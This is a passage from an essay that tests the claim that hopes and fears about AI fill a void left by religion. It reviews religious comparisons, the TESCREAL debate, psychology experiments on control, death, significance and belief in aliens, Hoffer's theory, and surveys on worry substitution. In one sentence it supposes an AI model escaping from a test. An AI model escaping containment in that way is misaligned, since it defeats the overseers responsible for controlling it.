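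Other researchers had already said much the same to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, noted that Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February had about 1 million views in its first two days, and Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million. He attributed the larger audience this time mainly to timing. Opinion in the United States had turned against data centres since the spring, and 64 per cent of people in one poll said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. He added that a claim can seem more plausible just because people keep seeing it.

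Lichtenberg's numbers are some evidence against the view that the story's religious shape explains its appeal. When Sharma warned in February that "the world is in peril", any void in his readers' lives was presumably already there.

Writers were comparing AI to religion before Coxon resigned. In August, Time published Bucar's *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), about what she called the "eschatology" of technology leaders. Several more comparisons appeared over the following weeks, and Coxon's post prompted at least two of them.

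Nils Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) recounts a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired. Kelly complained that AI was supposed to bring either heaven on earth or everyone's death, with "nothing in between", which he found silly. He expects slow, uneven improvement that brings new problems at every step. Gilman applies Eric Voegelin's criticism of fascism and communism to Silicon Valley, "doomer and rapture-expecting alike". In both stories, he argues, a small group of initiates believes it is overseeing a technical process that will soon deliver the last judgement.

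Gilman and Kelly applied the comparison to both sides, as Krier and Farrell did. Most of the other writers aimed it at the people building AI. Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) described a "cult of AI" among billionaires who want to replace human workers and democratic government. Solnit's *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026) started from Coxon's warning and set the "worshippers of machines" against human beings. Sammons's *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (2026), published in a Catholic magazine, called the movement "an ape of Catholicism". These writers use "religion" largely as an accusation, and they are more interested in what the belief lets powerful people do than in any need it meets.

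Sam Kahn, in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (2026), had a similar target but looked more closely at the texts. Kahn first took Elon Musk's prediction that money would not matter in 2036 as economics, then decided it was preaching, because a preacher who announces the millennium can ask for tithes today. He also quoted Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper on whether people are living in a computer simulation, in which Bostrom himself makes the religious comparison, saying that those running the simulation would be "like gods" to those inside it and might reward or punish them. Kahn's point about Musk is good, but it explains how the prediction helps Musk sell rockets and cars, not why his customers would believe it. They might believe him because he is rich and has been right before.

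Emmett Rensin, in *We Want AI to Kill Us All* (2026), is the only one of these writers to centre his argument on a psychological need. He argues that people in general, whatever they think of AI, long for a superior judge to see how wicked they have been and destroy them. This would supply the judgement that the fearful story lacks. His evidence is an analogy with theories of suicide from Freud onwards. The essay is powerful as literature, but its claim is hard to test because Rensin also says that people usually deny such fantasies, so a reader who feels no wish to be killed by a machine can't count that as evidence against him.

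### The quarrel over "TESCREAL"

Maréchal and Sammons both used the label "TESCREAL", which the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined for seven overlapping sets of ideas: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these are about enhancing human beings, settling space, building superhuman AI, reasoning better, doing the most good and protecting the distant future. Torres calls the bundle "a new, secular religion" and says that some twentieth-century atheists invented it after deciding that their lives lacked the meaning and hope religion used to provide. This is close to Krier's claim, though Torres considers the result dangerous.

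In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, the writer Ozy Brennan replied that people can share assumptions without sharing a creed. Yudkowsky and Andreessen want opposite things from AI research, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that intelligent life can spread to the stars. Brennan compared them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be noticeable to a medieval peasant but doesn't mean they have the same politics.

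Brennan also pointed out that people accept some of the seven ideas without the others. An effective altruist may worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman, and many people who work on AI have never heard of most of these movements. People can also use the vocabulary without accepting the ideas. A safety researcher who says "doom" at work may have picked the word up from colleagues.

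Brennan conceded more on the question of meaning. Brennan wrote that atheists have looked for purpose in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. This answers the charge that such people are dangerous, but Torres may still be right about why some of them joined.

### From the shape of a story to its use

Geraci did try to show that the stories serve a religious purpose as well as resembling religious stories. He borrowed the term "authentic fake" from the historian of religion David Chidester, who uses it for practices that are fraudulent but still serve real religious purposes, such as giving people meaning and a community. Geraci applied it to transhumanist groups, where it is plausible because they have members and shared activities that a researcher could study. His evidence about the wider public is weaker. In a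 survey that he advertised on a robotics website, 30 per cent of enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, but someone may have read one of Kurzweil's books out of curiosity and rejected its claims.

One reason for caution is that any account of a possible catastrophe will resemble older ones, because it has to describe a present danger, the moment it strikes, and who survives. Thelot's outline fits a film about an asteroid, and Thelot uses scientists who divert an asteroid as an example of the saving intervention. Even so, Thelot infers from the likeness that warnings about AI are "of less concern in the making of policy". By the same reasoning, a government would have to ignore its astronomers' warnings about a real asteroid.

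People can tell the same story about the end of the world and differ on whether it offers any hope, as they did with nuclear war. In Geraci's account, Americans of every kind feared a war with the Soviet Union that might end the world. Some Christians thought the coming Kingdom of God justified such a war and even made it necessary, so they could look past it to a better world. Scientists and film-makers who pictured the same war did not have that comfort.

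Geraci explained in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse* that ancient apocalypses encouraged suffering people with God's promise of a new world. A forecast of human extinction from AI contains no such promise. If it still comforts a campaigner, the comfort must come from something else, perhaps her friends in the movement or having urgent work to do. Religion News Service reports that some Christians feel "a certain grim satisfaction" when events seem to confirm their predictions about the end times. A campaigner might feel this too when an AI model escapes from a test, but nobody could find that out by analysing her leaflets.

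Stories about AI can resemble religious ones because of a Christian upbringing, science fiction, a wish to sell shares or the subject itself. The resemblance would be good evidence for Krier if people with a void in their lives told such stories and other people didn't. Among the five invented cases, the activist and the safety researcher could sign the same statement about extinction.

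## Whether a lack of meaning draws people to sweeping beliefs

Psychologists have studied whether an unmet need draws people to beliefs about things other than AI, usually by making volunteers feel powerless, mortal or humiliated for a few minutes and then asking what they believe. Three theories predict that such feelings strengthen people's attachment to God, their country or a cause. The theories differ on which need is responsible, and some of their best-known experiments have not held up.

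### Powerlessness and a God in control

According to compensatory control theory, people find it hard to bear the thought that events are random. When they can't control something themselves, they take comfort in believing that God, a government or some other power does. A farmer who can do nothing about a drought might come to believe more firmly that God sends the rain.

In *God and the Government*, Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2008) asked volunteers to describe a pleasant recent event in their lives. Some had to choose an event they had fully controlled, and others one they had not controlled at all. The volunteers then rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman being, controlled events in the universe. Those who had described an event outside their control gave higher ratings. The task made no difference when the questions described God as a creator instead of a controller,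 so the volunteers seemed to want control and not just comfort. Researchers had cited the paper about 600 times by 2018, although the effect came from groups of only nine people.

*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) reports a repeat of the experiment with 438 Dutch and 391 American adults. Kay was on the team, which fixed its methods and analysis in advance. On a seven-point scale of belief in a controlling God, Americans who had recalled a lack of control averaged 3.37, against 3.20 for the others. In the Netherlands, those who had recalled a lack of control scored lower than the others, 2.55 against 2.76. The American data were about 11 times as likely if the task had no effect as if it had the predicted effect, and the Dutch data were about 5 times as likely.

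This doesn't refute the theory, because the task failed to make people feel powerless. Participants recalled suitable events, but doing so did not change how much control they felt they had over their lives. One American described a dinner at which a neighbour had paid the bill without anyone noticing, which is unlikely to have been frightening. Hoogeveen and colleagues also point to seven earlier experiments by van Elk and Lodder, in which similar tasks had worked no better.

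Hoogeveen and colleagues did find that Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God (a correlation of −0.14, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Feeling powerless may have led these people to faith, but the belief could also have come first, since people who think God plans everything have a good reason to say they aren't in charge of their lives. The researchers found no correlation in the Netherlands. They suggest that Dutch people may get their sense of order from the government or from science, though they did not test this.

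Some experiments have found the effect with secular beliefs. Goode, Keefer and Molina, in *A Compensatory Control Account of Meritocracy*, found that a threat to Americans' sense of control strengthened their belief that hard work guarantees success. But *Control Deprivation Decreases, Not Increases, Belief in a Controlling God* (2019), an online experiment with 246 people, found that such a threat weakened belief in a controlling God among those who saw themselves as highly independent. Such people may prefer to win back control themselves, so if AI makes them feel powerless, they might start a campaign instead of putting their faith in something else.

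The theory fits the hopeful story about AI better than the fearful one. Someone who has lost her job may be glad to hear that technology is advancing according to a law, as Kurzweil claims. In the fearful story, soon nobody will be in control, which ought to make a powerless person feel worse. Later versions of the theory avoid this problem because in them any orderly account of the world can comfort people who feel powerless, even the theory that Alzheimer's disease follows fixed stages. A dated forecast of extinction is orderly in that sense, but so are many other beliefs, and a theory this broad does little to explain why someone would choose a story about AI.

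### Reminders of death

According to terror management theory, people cope with their fear of death by holding on to a worldview, such as a religion or love of their country, that makes them part of something lasting. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly. Greenberg and colleagues (1994) had some American volunteers think about their own deaths. These volunteers then preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one more strongly than a control group did.

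*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes how 21 American laboratories repeated this experiment with more than 2,200 people. About half followed a procedure the organisers had worked out with several of the original authors, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. The timing may have mattered, because the laboratories collected their data in the months before and after Donald Trump's election in 2016, and at least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study then. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalyses the data under many different assumptions, most of which still gave evidence against the effect.

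The first step of the theory has stronger evidence. In *Registered Replication Report*, a study of 3,447 people in 11 countries, Rife and colleagues (2025) showed that researchers can prompt thoughts of death, and that the effect is strongest when they measure those thoughts straight away. They did not test the second step, that thinking about death makes people cling to a worldview.

In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) reviewed between 643 and 825 studies of that step, depending on the analysis. Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work, so a simple average of published results will be too high. The reviewers tried several ways of correcting for this and got conflicting answers. They concluded that some of the studies had probably detected something real, but that most were too small and many individual results may be spurious.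 The average study had about 28 people in each group, and the reviewers recommended 200.

Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) is much harsher about the same data. It estimates that up to 43 per cent of the significant results could be false positives, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out 100 per cent. It makes an exception for 15 studies, arguing that their results are too strong to be due to chance, though they might be due to errors or fraud. Even on the reviewers' more favourable reading, a single positive experiment about death and worldviews is weak evidence.

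The theory applies readily to hopeful stories about AI, since some of them promise an escape from death. The fearful story is a reminder of death. If the theory is right, someone who reads that AI may kill everyone should hold more firmly to what she already believes. A Christian would become more devout and a patriot more patriotic. The theory could therefore explain why a committed campaigner becomes more committed, but it does less to explain how she came to believe the fearful story.

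### The wish to matter

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski has a theory that is closer to Krier's idea of a void. Kruglanski, Molinario and colleagues (2022) argue in *Significance-Quest Theory* that everyone needs to feel that they matter to people whose respect they want. The need becomes urgent after failure, rejection or humiliation, or when someone sees a chance to win admiration. People then look for a story about what a worthwhile person does, and for a group that believes the story and will respect them for living up to it. An engineer who has just been passed over for promotion might meet people who think that nothing is more admirable than saving humanity from AI, and could earn their respect by joining the effort.

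Webber, Babush and colleagues (2018) tested part of this theory in *The road to extremism*. In one experiment, American students recalled a time they had felt humiliated. Both Democrats and Republicans then supported their own party's extreme positions more strongly than a control group did. The researchers argue that humiliation makes people unsure of themselves, so they want the certainty that extreme ideologies offer. They also surveyed imprisoned extremists in the Philippines and Sri Lanka, and found that those who felt less significant tended to hold more extreme views. But this link could run the other way, because prison is humiliating and may be most humiliating for the people most committed to their cause.

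The students became more extreme in a direction they had already chosen. Someone who converts to a story about AI has to adopt a new belief, and the experiment did not show that humiliation makes people do that.

*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) combined 75 samples, with 30,082 people in total, to study four needs: belonging, self-esteem, reputation and self-actualization, which includes a sense of meaning. Overall, it found no significant link between these needs and violent extremism or the attitudes that can lead to it, but the result depended on what researchers had measured. People whose needs were better satisfied were slightly less extreme, with a correlation of −0.09. People who more strongly desired things like belonging or respect were more extreme, with a correlation of 0.21. Squaring these figures shows that satisfaction accounts for less than 1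 per cent of the variation in extremism, and desire for about 4 per cent.

This difference matters for Krier's claim because he wrote of both a void and an appetite. A person who already has plenty of meaning can still want more. Wood and Hales's figures fit an appetite better than a void, but they don't isolate meaning from the other needs. The needs were also positively associated with Islamist extremism and negatively associated with far-left extremism, so these figures can't be used to predict the pattern for views about AI.

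Most people with strong views about AI aren't violent, which also limits the comparison. *Living on the Edge*, published by ISSEP, a society for existential psychology, comes closest to Krier's idea of a totalizing narrative. It says extremism results when one story about oneself becomes so dominant that the others fade away. That could happen to a peaceful campaigner too. But researchers in this field don't agree on how to measure its basic concepts. *The significance quest theory and the 3N model*, a review of 84 studies, found that the studies measured significance, stories and groups in very different ways.

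The theory also allows people to seek significance without having lost any. PsyPost's *Radical leaders inspire stronger devotion because they make followers feel significant* reports on five studies of elections in the United States and Poland, with more than 2,100 participants. The researchers' explanation was that a radical leader's cause seems more urgent and transformative than a moderate's, so followers feel that their actions matter more. That could explain how the invented activist found a purpose in AI even if her life as a teacher had been full.

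### Aliens as a substitute for God

Unlike these experiments, *We are not alone* (Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance, 2017) tested whether a secular belief takes the place of religion in particular. It studied the belief that intelligent aliens visit Earth and that governments hide the evidence. Like gods, these aliens are said to be far cleverer than people and to watch over them, but believing in them doesn't require accepting anything supernatural. The same is true of a superintelligent AI, so this is probably the closest existing test of Krier's idea.

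In the first of four studies, 274 students at an American university read either an essay arguing that human life is meaningless and cosmically insignificant or one about the limitations of computers. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how far they agreed that there is intelligent life on other planets, that UFOs are real, and that the government is keeping information about aliens secret. The students who had read that life is meaningless averaged 4.71, and the others 3.96. Which essay they read accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. Sex made a bigger difference, with men averaging 4.80 and women 3.82.

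The first of the three statements is a poor measure of a need for meaning, because an astronomer could agree with it just from the number of planets. Routledge and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to be open to the idea of life elsewhere, and their last study used a longer questionnaire about alien visits and cover-ups.

In the second study, of 537 students, the 74 atheists and agnostics averaged 5.80 on the same scale and the Christians averaged 4.74. This fits the idea that aliens stand in for God, but the two groups might also differ in other ways, such as how much science fiction they read.

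The last two studies, of 129 and 206 students, measured meaning in life directly. In both, less religious students reported less meaning in their lives, students with less meaning were more likely to be searching for it, and those who were searching believed more in aliens. These links were small. In the first of the two studies, life satisfaction did not correlate significantly with belief in aliens, so the belief did not seem to be a response to unhappiness in general.

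A lack of meaning predicted belief in aliens less reliably than the search for meaning did. The correlation between having meaning and believing in aliens was −0.29 in the third study but only −0.09 in the fourth, too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation for searching was 0.28 in the third study and 0.18 in the fourth. Wood and Hales's much larger analysis also found that wanting something predicted belief more consistently than lacking it.

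The students in these two studies answered every question in a single session, so the order of the chain comes from the theory, not the data. A student might have believed in aliens first, then begun to doubt what his church taught, and then wondered what his life meant. Routledge and colleagues describe their effects as relatively small, and doubt that aliens are a major source of meaning for most non-religious people. They also mention a 2013 finding by Farias and colleagues that non-religious people believe more strongly in science after an existential threat. Faith in science resembles the hopeful camp's feelings about AI more closely than belief in UFOs does.

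Routledge's later work suggests that people differ greatly in how much they want meaning. He told the Templeton Foundation, which partly funded the alien studies, that some people think about it all the time and others "just honestly don't care for the most part". This is consistent with Krier's claim, which is only about "some people".

A stronger test would be to follow people for several years as they leave their churches. If Krier is right, those who miss religion should be more likely than those who don't to take up a sweeping political or technological belief after leaving. If the new belief usually comes first, it may be the reason they left.

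### What nobody has measured about AI

Nobody appears to have measured both a lack of meaning and views about AI's future in the same people. So there is no direct evidence for or against Krier's central claim, and the case for it rests on analogies with beliefs about God, political parties and aliens.

*AI and the Mechanics of Belief*, from Brown University's CNTR, outlines a project by an undergraduate, Solomon Goluboff-Schragger, and the historian Holly Case. It similarly suggests that secularization helped to break up people's shared sense of truth and left a "cultural vacuum" that AI is now filling. The project studies the design of AI models, the language of their developers, and the media, so it has the same weakness as the comparisons between AI stories and religious ones.

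Ordinary opinion polls would not settle this either. A question about whether people are worried or excited about AI would group an illustrator who has lost commissions with an activist who has given up her job. If churchgoers were more worried than atheists, that might be because of what their churches teach. And if people with little meaning in their lives were more afraid of AI, general anxiety could explain both, without either causing the other.

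A useful survey would ask people how much meaning they have, how much they want, how anxious they are and whether they were raised in a religion. It would ask separately what they expect from AI and what part that expectation plays in their lives, because Krier's claim is about the part it plays. The survey would also need to be large. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 180 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.21, and nearly 1,000 for one of 0.09. They would need still more if few of the people surveyed had strong views about AI.

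Recruiting from campaign groups would provide enough people with strong views, but if an activist's beliefs about AI have filled a void in her life, she will now say that her life is full of meaning, and the survey won't show that she lacked it before. Kay and colleagues had a similar problem, since a volunteer who had just affirmed her faith in a controlling God might no longer feel powerless. They checked how their task affected feelings of control in a separate group. Researchers studying beliefs about AI would have to question people before they joined a movement, perhaps by surveying several thousand computer science students and then surveying them again a few years later.

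An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give people Routledge's essay on the meaninglessness of life and then ask them about AI. They would need a new control essay, because the original, on the limitations of computers, might itself change people's views of AI. A positive result would show that a passing doubt about life's meaning can affect what people say about AI, but not that it leads anyone to make a major life change, such as giving up a job teaching chemistry.

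### Purpose or identity

People who replied to Krier's post suggested another explanation, that identity and being on the right side matter more than purpose. An accelerationist may enjoy having allies, opponents to laugh at and confidence that he will turn out to be right. He could get all of this from e/acc even if he had never wondered what his life was for.

Much of the evidence for a need for significance fits this explanation equally well. The humiliated students may have moved closer to their parties because they wanted to stand with their own side. Kruglanski and colleagues define significance as social worth, which depends on other people's respect, and they treat the need to belong as part of it. A hermit who prays for the world may have a strong sense of purpose but very little social worth. Because the theory does not distinguish purpose from social worth, evidence for it can't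 show whether Krier or his critics are right.

*Ideological passion and violent activism* (2022) comes closer to separating personal motives from group identity. In an experiment with 612 supporters of Black Lives Matter, the researchers threatened either the participants' own significance or that of their group. People with an obsessive passion for a cause tend to be more open to violent activism, and the threat to their own significance strengthened this tendency, while the threat to the group did not. An earlier survey of 238 people about passion for the Republican Party showed the same pattern. If group identity were the main motive, the threat to the group should have had some effect. But the desire for other people's respect is also a personal motive, and it could explain these results without a lack of meaning, so they support Krier's claim only a little.

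For AI, the two explanations make different predictions about a campaigner.

| What happens | If purpose matters more | If identity matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can see what she does for the cause | She works as hard as before | She does less |
| Her group changes its mind about AI | She keeps her view and leaves | She changes her mind too |
| The rival camp makes AI safe | She is relieved but has lost her direction | She resents their getting the credit |
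| She reads that life is meaningless | AI becomes more important to her | Little changes |
| She reads an insult to her camp | Little changes | Her views harden |

Researchers could test the last two predictions in one experiment by giving some campaigners the essay on meaninglessness, some an insulting article about their movement, and some a neutral text. The second prediction needs more care, since a campaigner might follow her group out of trust in its judgement. It would help to know whether she read the group's reasons before changing her mind.

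The same person could also have both motives at different times. The activist may have joined because the work gave her a direction, and stayed because all her friends are now campaigners. If asked today why she campaigns, she would probably give whichever reason she finds more flattering, so her behaviour would be better evidence. A campaign group could thank a random half of its volunteers by name on its website, leave the rest anonymous, and count the hours each half worked over the following months.

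## Whether something else would take AI's place

Krier wrote that without AI, the same people would be as anxious or excited about something else. This is a counterfactual about individuals, and nobody can observe the life in which the chemistry teacher never heard of AI and so never became an activist. Nearly everyone would worry about something without AI, but for Krier to be right about the teacher, she would have to worry just as much, perhaps enough to give up her job.

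### Hoffer's interchangeable movements

The classic source for this idea is *The True Believer* (1951) by Eric Hoffer, an American dockworker who wrote philosophy. Hoffer argued that religious, nationalist and revolutionary movements draw their early followers from the same kinds of people, who see their lives as spoiled and want to escape themselves. He thought fierce devotion to a great cause lets them do that. The doctrine matters much less, so someone ready to join one movement is usually ready to join any effective one. Hoffer concluded that "all mass movements are interchangeable" and that each gains followers at the expense of the rest.

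His examples came mostly from recent history. In Germany before Hitler, he wrote, a restless youth was often as likely to join the Communists as the Nazis. The Nazi commander Ernst Röhm boasted that he could turn the reddest Communist into a nationalist in four weeks, while the Communist Karl Radek saw the Nazi Brownshirts as future recruits. In tsarist Russia, some Jewish families had one child among the revolutionaries and another among the Zionists. The mother of the Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann said she would be well off either way. If her revolutionary son was right, she would be happy in Russia, and if Chaim was right, she would go to live in Palestine.

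Hoffer may have chosen these anecdotes because they suited him. According to Philosophy Now's *The True Believer Revisited*, he relied on years of reflection and on what he had seen of fascism, Nazism and communism during the Great Depression. He did not count how many Communists became Nazis, or how many equally frustrated Germans joined nothing. Röhm had an interest in sounding persuasive. The Weizmann brothers are even weaker evidence, since neither changed sides in the story and the treatment of Jews in Russia gave both good reason to want drastic change. Wikipedia's article on *The True Believer* reports that many scholars have answered Hoffer with examples of groups whose members rarely switched. Hoffer called his explanations theories and offered them as suggestions, even where he sounded certain.

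One of his quotations also limits his thesis. Hitler said that a Communist would always become a National Socialist but that a trade-union boss never would. If Hitler was right, few people other than zealots can swap causes. That would fit Krier's claim, which was only about some people.

Hoffer's theory fits accelerationists better than it fits people who fear AI. He thought that movements succeed by preaching extravagant hope and that people who fear the future cling to the present. A mother who wants governments to halt AI so that her children can live much as she did is clinging to the present. She may hope her campaign will win, but she doesn't despise the world as it is, as Hoffer's true believers do, or want to wreck it for the sake of a new one.

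He also allowed for substitutes that are not movements, such as emigration, which offers change and a new beginning. He thought it plausible that there would have been no Fascist or Nazi revolution if the United States and the British Empire had welcomed mass migration from Europe after the First World War. The guess is interesting, but allowing such substitutes makes the theory hard to refute. If a campaigner who loses interest in AI can satisfy the same need by emigrating or having a child, almost anything she does next will seem to confirm it.

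### Two replies about substitutes

One person who replied to Krier's post doubted that anything else in recent years had promised to remake the world as AI does. This is a fair point about people who are hopeful about AI. Someone who expects AI to end disease and poverty would have struggled to find an equal promise in smartphones or cryptocurrency. People who fear AI could more easily have found another threat to whole societies, such as climate change or nuclear war. Krier could answer that communism and Christianity promised at least as much as AI and are still available. But people can only be as excited about a substitute if they believe in it, and an engineer who finds the case for AI convincing may find the case for the Second Coming absurd.

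Andrew Curran, the AI commentator, replied that he had given up on the world for years until GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, gave him hope in 2022. His account illustrates the void well because he describes a lack that existed before AI, which an observer usually can't see, and says that AI ended it. It also fits Hoffer's view that one of the strongest attractions of a movement was a substitute for hope that people could no longer find in their own lives.

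But the same account suggests that other causes could not easily have taken AI's place. During the years when Curran had given up, he could have joined a climate campaign, a political party or a church, but none of them restored his hope. By Hoffer's reasoning, someone so ready for a cause should have found one sooner. Krier might say that Curran would have found something else in 2023, and nobody can prove otherwise. Curran's hope may also have been a response to evidence, since the language models of 2022 could do things that most people had not expected. And he described his despair after it had lifted, when people tend to exaggerate the contrast. His is only one case, but it shows that Krier could be right that AI fills a void even if other causes could not have filled it.

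### Following the same people over time

Researchers can indirectly test whether another cause would take AI's place by surveying the same people repeatedly and tracking how their other worries change as AI becomes more or less alarming. The results could help distinguish between three hypotheses. If causes substitute for one another, a person's concern about AI should rise as their concern about other things falls. If temperament drives concern, people who worry a lot about one danger should worry a lot about all of them. If evidence drives concern, it should change with events, in calm and anxious people alike.

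Suppose Anna is a worrier and Ben is not. Each rates their concern about AI and about climate change from 0 to 10. Then an AI system causes a serious accident, nothing much happens to the climate, and they rate both again. The numbers here are invented.

| | Anna, AI | Anna, climate | Ben, AI | Ben, climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| After it, if causes substitute | 9 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
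| After it, if temperament decides | 6 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| After it, if evidence decides | 8 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Anna is more worried than Ben about both AI and climate in every row. A survey that questioned people only once would therefore show the two worries going together, even if one cause does substitute for the other. To detect substitution, researchers need to see Anna's climate score fall as her AI score rises.

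Krier's claim is that temperament shapes how much people worry and that another subject would take AI's place. Anna has 14 points of worry and Ben has 5, and on Krier's view these totals would stay about the same while the subject changed. Good news about AI would test this better than an accident, because Krier asked what people would feel without AI. Suppose engineers proved AI safe. Anna's six points of worry about AI should then move to climate change, nuclear war or a subject the researchers didn't ask about if Krier is right, but most of them should disappear if evidence had been driving her concern.

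Real answers would be harder to interpret, because someone who thinks AI could help terrorists make a virus has a reason to become more worried about AI and pandemics at the same time, whatever her temperament. Researchers have mostly measured worry, so Krier's claim has been tested even less for people who are excited about AI.

### Worries that go together

No long-running survey of this kind appears to have included AI. The nearest evidence is an April 2023 poll in which YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were about nine possible causes of human extinction. Two-thirds were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and the same share about world war. The figures were 53 per cent for a pandemic, 52 per cent for climate change, 46 per cent for AI and 25 per cent for an alien invasion.

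Ten per cent of Americans were concerned about all nine, including aliens, and 17 per cent were concerned about none. If the nine worries were unrelated, fewer than 0.1 per cent of people would have all of them and about 0.3 per cent would have none, based on multiplying the percentages. So some people tend to worry about nearly everything, while others worry about nearly nothing.

The same pattern appears among worries about AI. For *What concerns people about AI?*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 about 16 dangers, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence. Every worry correlated positively with every other, at 0.48 on average, so someone worried about plagiarism was likely to worry about killer drones too. Religiosity did not predict overall concern, although more spiritual people were slightly more worried. This does not support the idea that AI worries mainly fill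 a gap left by religion, but probably few of the respondents were devoted to the subject.

Studies that did not ask about AI also found that people who worried more about one problem tended to worry more about others. *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* covered 517 young people in Britain and found only positive correlations among eight worries. *Worry About COVID-19 and Other Extreme Events Amongst Educators in Australia* found correlations of 0.30 to 0.52 among worries about pandemics, bushfires, extreme weather and critical incidents such as a death or suicide.

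Temperament is the natural explanation, though part of the pattern may come from people who choose high ratings on any survey. But temperament can't explain all of it. Among the young Britons, worry about climate change correlated at 0.46 with worry about politics but only 0.11 with worry about their careers. A general tendency to worry would have linked climate worry to both about equally. In the YouGov poll, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools feared extinction from AI, against 37 per cent of those who never used them, yet the two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons. Something about AI itself, or about the kind of people who use it, must account for that difference.

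### What the pandemic did to climate worry

Psychologists had already proposed a hypothesis close to substitution, called the "finite pool of worry", in which people have a limited capacity for worry, so worry about a new danger replaces worry about an old one. Ekinci and Van Lange contrast it with "affect generalization", in which worry about one problem spreads to others. Researchers could compare the two using COVID-19, because it was new, frightening and not directly related to the climate.

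Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth measure, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent COVID-19.

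Evensen and colleagues did find a drop in attention. In about 124 million British tweets, the share mentioning "climate" fell by more than half once the pandemic began. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry* (2023) similarly concluded that attention to threats may be finite but that there is little evidence that worry is. People who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change.

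*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed, and mentions research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008, and suggest that climate change may since have become a permanent worry for many people. AI is a newer worry for most people, so it might be easier to push out than climate change was in 2020.

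The result about attention may matter more for Krier's claim than the result about worry. The chemistry teacher can fear both AI and climate change, but she can't work full time for two campaigns. Without AI, something else could have filled her evenings and weekends, even if no other fear would have replaced her fear of AI. This doesn't show whether she would have given that time to another cause or spent it with her old friends.

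Events can also raise one fear without lowering others. In January 2022, 43 per cent of Britons told YouGov that nuclear war was among the likeliest causes of human extinction. After Russia invaded Ukraine, 61 per cent did. The share naming climate change barely moved, from 42 to 41 per cent, and the shares naming other causes stayed about the same. The evidence hypothesis predicts this pattern, while substitution does not, although it's impossible to tell from the published percentages whether calm people's answers changed as much as anxious people's.

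### Beliefs about the end of the world

Matthew Billet, a psychologist now at the University of California, Irvine, studied people's beliefs about the end of the world, whatever they think will cause it. He and three colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. In the main American sample of 1,409, nearly a third believed the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Like Krier, Billet set aside whether such beliefs are accurate and looked at their effects.

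His questionnaire covers five aspects of a person's belief: how near the end of the world is, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much control the person has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. Each American then read about one kind of global risk, chosen at random from economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks (the last included unregulated AI). People who thought the end was near saw the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget.

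This suggests that people can bring a general expectation of disaster to whichever danger they face, as Krier's claim requires. But because each person rated only one kind of risk, the study can't show that the same person would have been equally alarmed by another. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, adds that the beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers had allowed for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative feelings, so an anxious temperament doesn't fully explain those responses.

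Billet's results also count against Hoffer's view that the doctrine hardly matters. People who thought a divine force would end the world were less willing to support preventive measures, while people who thought humans would end it saw the risks as greater. If the chemistry teacher had joined a church that preached the last days, she might have been just as certain of disaster and done much less to prevent it. Nonreligious Americans also thought the end was further off than religious Americans did. If people without religion usually replaced it with belief in a secular apocalypse, the two groups' answers should have been closer.

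### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Critics often say that talk of AI causing human extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, so that one worry about AI displaces another. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, some read about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

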